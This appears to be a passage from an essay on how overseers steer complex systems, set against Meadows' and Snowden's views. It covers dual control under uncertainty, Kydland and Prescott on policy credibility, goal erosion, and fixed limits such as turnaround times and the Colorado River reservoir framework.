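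The image of rebuilding a ship at sea suggests that institutions should reform gradually. A central bank that doubts its way of measuring inflation must keep setting interest rates while its economists develop a new measure, which they will check partly against the old one. But outside help is more common than the image implies. In the 1970s Congress abolished the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could make this change from outside the agency, though it has no comparable outside body to reform Congress itself.

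The American systems scientist Donella Meadows (2004) put the case for revision more strongly in *Dancing With Systems*: "Systems can't be controlled, but they can be designed and redesigned." She had trained at MIT among people who expected computer models to make prediction and control possible, but she came to think that complex, self-organizing systems do exactly what someone wants only temporarily, at best.

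One of Meadows's practical suggestions is to build policies that adjust themselves. When American oil imports were soaring, President Jimmy Carter suggested a petrol tax that would rise and fall with the share of oil that came from abroad. At one cent for each percentage point, the tax would be 40 cents when imports were 40% of consumption and zero if imports stopped. Meadows would add another feedback loop, through which people revise the policy itself as they learn. Carter's tax never passed, so it illustrates the design but gives no evidence of how well it works.

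Another of Meadows's examples undermines her slogan. To save energy, Dartmouth College took the thermostats out of individual offices and let a central computer set the temperature. When her room overheated, Meadows then had to phone an office across campus. The correction took hours or days and often went too far, so the temperature swung more than before. The redesign had replaced a good control system with a bad one, and the obvious remedy was to put the thermostats back. Her claim is more convincing for economies and ecosystems than for rooms, but people control parts of those systems too, as when officials close a hunting season.

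### Control through constraints

In *Control is key in managing a CAS* (The Cynefin Co, 2013), Dave Snowden, a management consultant who works on complexity, rejects another consultant's advice to give up control. In a complex adaptive system (CAS), as he describes it, the constraints and the people or things they constrain change each other. Managers can set boundaries, try small interventions, and then strengthen or weaken whatever emerges. Snowden calls all of this control, and thinks complex systems need more central and disciplined control than orderly ones.

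His favourite example is a children's party. Parents don't plan each child's movements, but they set limits and soon learn which ones the children will test. They would lose control of the party if they set no limits.

The dispute is partly about words, since Snowden uses a broad dictionary meaning of control. A boundary rules out some states without driving the system to a chosen one, so it does not meet Dennett's definition. But Snowden is right about a point that is easy to miss in talk of navigation, which is that an overseer who cannot choose an outcome may still be able to forbid several bad ones, just as a pilot who cannot choose the current still has full control of the rudder.

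Snowden is less keen on precise goals and prefers a general direction with room to adapt. In another post for The Cynefin Co, he writes that walkers have died in the mountains because they couldn't bring themselves to change or abandon a route. He accepts, though, that explicit targets work in narrow settings such as sales.

### Is navigation just control with missing information?

A control theorist can make a more fundamental objection, which is that every method above is ordinary control with a longer list of unknowns. The pilot doesn't know the ship's position, so position goes into the state. The engineer doesn't know b, so b goes in too. Klenske and Hennig describe this step, which goes back to Feldbaum. They join the physical state x and the unknown quantities θ into one larger state,

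$$z = (x, \theta),$$

and the problem becomes how to steer z, given probabilities for whatever the controller cannot see. The value of learning then needs no special treatment. A better estimate of θ improves later decisions, so a plan that looks far enough ahead will experiment when it pays to. The same calculation gives credit for flexibility, because it counts the later chances to change course.

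This reduction handles the robot's map, the cautious engineer, the small waste plants and even some unknown goals. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) describes a controller that isn't told the best operating point and has to infer it from the rewards it measures. At each step the controller weighs the distance to its current estimate of that point against its uncertainty about the estimate. However, the larger system is nonlinear even when the original one is simple, and most problems written in this form still can't be solved exactly.

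Reactions to a policy are harder to model this way. If people learn what an overseer is like only by watching what it does, the state can include their beliefs, and each action changes those beliefs as it would any other part of the state. But the builders on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain respond to the policy π before the government has built any levees, so a controller that picks the best action at each step will get their case wrong.

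In 1980 the economists Kydland and Prescott showed that a government can still plan step by step if it adds to the model's state a variable that tracks what it has led people to expect. It then has to honour those expectations even when breaking them would bring a better result. A control problem can therefore partly account for how people react to the policy. But an embedded overseer seldom knows how people would respond to untried rules, and it can seldom bind itself to the rule it chooses. Treating the problem as one of control doesn't help with either difficulty.

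How the reduction treats a change of goal depends on the kind of change. If the goal is fixed but unknown, like the best operating point, a controller can learn about it. The duck managers' discovery that harvest was a poor stand-in for hunters' satisfaction looks similar only in hindsight, because their models had no variable for satisfaction, and a controller cannot assign a probability to something its designers left out of θ. When the system changes what people want, as the video service did with Bob, the designer must still decide which preferences to serve, even if z includes all of them.

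The control theorist is therefore right that most of navigation needs no separate mathematics. But the distinction between control and navigation still affects how an overseer spends its time. An overseer that thinks of itself as a controller with missing information will look for better data and faster computers. These help with a drifting ship, but they don't help make a promise credible or choose between two sets of preferences.

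### When navigation becomes an excuse

An organization that says it is navigating can explain any failure as a change of course. Suppose a regulator limits a chemical plant to ten leaks a year. The plant has 12, so the regulator raises the limit to 12 to be realistic. The next year there are 14 leaks, and the limit rises to 14. The plant never exceeds its current limit by more than two leaks, but it now has 40% more leaks than the original limit allowed. Meadows called this pattern the erosion of goals, and her remedy was to "keep standards absolute".

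That advice can be reconciled with Neurath's willingness to replace any plank, and with her own enthusiasm for redesign, if the overseer doesn't revise a standard while failing to meet it. Mountaineers often agree before a climb on a time to turn back, wherever they are, because a tired climber within sight of the summit will find reasons to go on. On Everest in May 1996, several climbers kept going up past the early afternoon, when their teams should have turned round, and a storm caught them on the way down. Snowden's flexible walker also needs a fixed limit, chosen in advance.

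Johnson and Pine explain how to recognize programmes that are "adaptive in name only". These programmes write down no competing hypotheses and have no rule for what will change if the results are disappointing, so they collect data for years and learn nothing. In the Grand Canyon, where warmer water may let smallmouth bass spread below a dam, Johnson and Pine want managers to state in advance which observations would lead to which measures. An overseer that can't name any result that would make it change course or stop isn't using its measurements to steer.

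A limit also has to be hard to change for whoever would gain from changing it. Binding rules can achieve this, but they go wrong when circumstances change, so it makes sense to save them for irreversible harm. Within such limits, an overseer can revise its plans as often as it likes. The Interior Department (2026) manages the Colorado River in these two layers. In August it set a ten-year framework with a range for operating the Lake Powell and Lake Mead reservoirs, but it fixed detailed rules only for 2027 and 2028. The department describes the range as broad, and the range won't limit the department if it permits whatever the department would have done anyway.
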